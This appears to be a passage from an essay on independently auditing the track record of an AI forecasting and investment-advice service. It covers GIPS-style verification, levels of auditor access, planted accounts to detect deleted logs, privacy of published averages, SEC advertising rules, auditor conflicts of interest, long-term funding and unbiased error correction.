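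The CFA Institute's GIPS standards let the investment firm choose its verifier. The verifier must be independent and must not test its own work. *Introduction to the GIPS® Standards* lists expert advice on applying the standards as one of the benefits of verification. A verifier that gives this advice must be careful not to check procedures it designed.

In a verification, the verifier checks only a firm's procedures, but the firm can pay for a separate performance examination of a particular composite or fund.

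| | What it certifies | What it does not certify |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | The firm's policies for grouping accounts and for calculating, presenting and distributing performance meet the standards, and the firm applies them throughout | Any particular return, or every part of the firm's claim to comply |
| Performance examination | The verifier has tested one composite or fund in more detail | The firm's other results, or the manager's skill |

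An equivalent verification of Halyard's company might confirm that it logs every forecast and has a sound rule for missing answers, but Halyard's Brier score could still contain an arithmetic error or be worse than the market's. A buyer who sees the word "verified" should ask whether the auditor recalculated the score or only checked the procedures.

GIPS is voluntary, and a member of the CFA Institute's technical committee told Shashoua that managers of alternative investments such as private equity avoid complying if nobody requires it. Large investors don't require it because they don't want to limit whom they can hire. AI services will probably avoid audits too unless enough buyers refuse to consider a service without one.

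### Four levels of access

The conclusions an auditor can draw depend on how much of Halyard it can see. A developer interface, or API, lets other software send questions directly to the model.

| Access | What the auditor can learn | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | How good the answers were that an ordinary customer would have received | Whether other customers got the same quality, and why the answers changed |
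| Developer interface | How accurate one version was with fixed settings, and how much its answers vary | Whether the public product uses the same version and settings |
| Logs | How good the service was on the questions customers really asked | Whether the company deleted or changed entries |
| Version history | Which version gave each answer, and how many variants the company tried | Whether the history is complete |

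An auditor with access only to the public product can produce a sound live record. More access mainly helps to explain the results and extend them to more customers. But it makes the auditor depend on the company's cooperation, so the auditor should keep using ordinary accounts and compare what those accounts receive with what the company supplies.

For example, the auditor can check the logs with questions it has secretly sent through those accounts. The company first publishes a hash of its complete log, so that it can't change the log later. The auditor then reveals its accounts and looks for its questions in the log. If the company has deleted the worst 5 percent of its forecasts, and 60 planted questions were as likely as any others to be among them, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent.

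The auditor has to open new accounts after each check, because the company now knows the old ones.

### Protecting trade secrets and customers

The company behind Halyard may worry that an auditor will reveal its prompts or data sources to a rival. The auditor can inspect them on the company's own computers and leave with only the findings. Between visits, the company can supply hashes of its prompts and model files to show that they have not changed.

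Matching hashes don't prove that Halyard is using those files. During a visit, the auditor can run the inspected model on some questions and compare its answers with those from the public product. If the company rents its model from a supplier, it has no model files to show, and the auditor must rely on the supplier's version identifier.

The contract should let the company correct factual errors and point out trade secrets before publication, but the auditor must have the final say over the results. The auditor should also publish a list of any access the company refused.

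Customers' conversations need more protection, because people tell a financial adviser about their debts, illnesses and divorces. Removing names is often not enough, since a message from "the only dentist in town" may still identify its writer. The auditor can avoid most of the risk by using invented clients. To measure real customers' results, the company can run the auditor's software on its own records and hand over only averages, after the auditor has tested the software on planted accounts.

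Averages can also reveal private information. Suppose one table shows that 21 customers in a town gained an average of $100, while another shows that the 20 of them under 65 gained an average of $150. The first group gained $2,100 in total and the second gained $3,000, so the one older customer must have lost $900. The auditor should therefore check for groups that differ by only a few customers, as well as for small groups.

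### Rules on advertised performance

Under its marketing rule, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires the investment advisers it regulates to show performance after fees in any advertisement that shows performance before fees. Guidance from January 2026 covers when an adviser may deduct a typical fee instead of the actual one, according to K&L Gates' *United States*.

Deducting fees matters a great deal when a service charges a flat subscription. If Halyard costs $240 a year, the fee lowers the annual return by 1.2 percentage points for a customer with $20,000 invested and by 4.8 points for one with $5,000. The auditor should report returns after fees for several account sizes.

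The marketing rule also covers hypothetical performance, which includes backtests. An adviser who advertises it must have procedures to ensure it is relevant to the intended audience and explain the assumptions and risks. Most enforcement actions under the rule have involved hypothetical performance, according to Private Equity Law Report's *Navigating Persistent Challenges and Ambiguities of the Marketing Rule*.

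In 2023, the SEC penalized the adviser Titan for advertising "annualized" returns of up to 2,700 percent on a cryptocurrency strategy. Titan had assumed that the strategy's performance in its first three weeks would continue for a year. With compounding, a three-week gain of about 21 percent would produce that figure.

The SEC has also acted against false claims about AI. In March 2024 two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 over such claims. Global Predictions had advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts". The cases concerned what the firms said about their technology, so the SEC did not have to score any forecasts.

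An independent record can help expose a false claim. The newsletter editor Stephen Leeb once advertised that his signals could have turned $10,000 into about $43 million over 12 years, roughly doubling the money every year. Hulbert pointed out in *Forbes* that Leeb had reconstructed this result afterwards. About two years later, the SEC accused Leeb of using false claims to attract investors to his mutual fund, and he paid a fine without admitting guilt.

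The marketing rule would probably apply to Halyard's personal investment advice, but it does not cover the Brier score for Halyard's election forecasts. General laws against false advertising still apply to that score, but they don't specify which questions to count or which baseline to use.

### Contest organizers and safety auditors

The organizations that compare AI and human forecasters often have an interest in the result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and disputes the parity claim on ForecastBench. It has called for a new contest with regular updates, questions from public and private decision makers, and a public dashboard. These changes would address several of its criticisms, but if Good Judgment also ran the contest, it would set the questions for its own forecasters. Metaculus has a milder conflict because it enters its own bots in the contests it organizes.

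An organizer with a conflict of interest can still run a fair contest if it gives some of the work to others. One group could write the questions, another could judge the outcomes without seeing the forecasts, and anyone could recalculate the scores from published data. Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest would be difficult, because most people who know how to run a forecasting contest also forecast, sell forecasts or build forecasting systems.

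Newer organizations specialize in auditing AI companies, mostly for safety. METR, a research nonprofit, tests whether advanced models have dangerous abilities. Former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute in January 2026, and it promotes outside audits of leading developers' safety and security. Their experience negotiating access could help a forecasting auditor, but neither was set up to keep long-term forecasting records.

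According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House said on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. These audits concern safety, not forecasting records, so their results would not show how well a company's models forecast.

If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditors will face the same conflict of interest as those under Gujarat's old system. Reuters also reports a January 31, 2027 deadline for minimum standards for internal controls, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

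### Keeping the audit going

Hulbert's record has survived several changes of owner. According to Hulbert Ratings, CBS MarketWatch bought the digest in 2002, and Dow Jones bought MarketWatch in 2005. When Dow Jones closed the digest in 2016, Hulbert had four analysts and no buyer. He told Kiplinger that the database would no longer be maintained unless something happened soon. He then formed Hulbert Ratings, which started from the old calculations and has added its own since.

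The record continued because its founder was willing to start again. An audit meant to last for decades should not depend on one person, so it needs at least two people who can run every part of it and a named organization that will take over if the auditor fails. GIPS has a stronger structure because the CFA Institute supplies staff and money, and volunteers contribute technical knowledge. CFA Institute's *GIPS® Standards 2025 Year in Review* (2026) lists new guidance on verifiers' independence and several updated checklists. A long-running audit also needs this kind of routine upkeep.

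An auditor can calculate how much money to secure at the start. If an audit costs C a year and its fund earns a return of r above inflation, paying for T years requires:

Fund needed = C × [1 − (1 + r)^(−T)] ÷ r

An audit that costs $200,000 a year for 20 years needs a starting fund of about $3.0 million if the money earns 3 percent above inflation. Few auditors will have that much in advance, but they can set aside a smaller reserve to score the remaining forecasts if the audit winds down. If that scoring costs $20,000 a year for ten years, the reserve is about $171,000 at the same rate of return. With that reserve, the auditor could still score Halyard's 2036 fusion forecast if the audit stopped taking new forecasts in 2027.

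An outside organization, such as a university library, should also keep a copy of the data in escrow and release it under stated conditions, for example if the auditor closes or misses two yearly reports. The copy should include every question, answer, outcome and correction, along with the scoring software. It should also include the random strings that the auditor added before hashing, since nobody can check the published hashes without them.

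Hashes can become unreliable over such long periods. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, 22 years after that standard was published. To preserve the evidence that the files existed before anyone knew how to forge them, an auditor can hash the whole archive again with a newer method and publish the result while the old method is still sound.

### Correcting errors fairly

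A long audit will contain mistakes, and relying on complaints to find them can bias the record. Suppose the auditor scores 500 of Halyard's forecasts and makes 40 mistakes, each changing the squared error on one question by 0.25. Half the mistakes help Halyard and half hurt it, so its overall Brier score is still correct.

Halyard's company checks the scores and reports only the 20 errors that hurt Halyard. The auditor corrects these, but the 20 errors that helped Halyard remain and make its Brier score look better by 20 × 0.25 ÷ 500, or 0.01. A real edge over the market could easily be that small.

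The auditor should recheck a random sample of scores every year, whether or not anyone has complained, and let outsiders report errors that raised or lowered a score. If the sample contains many mistakes, the auditor should recheck the full record. Every few years, a second team should also recalculate the scores from the raw answers without using the auditor's software, because rerunning the same software would repeat any programming error in it.
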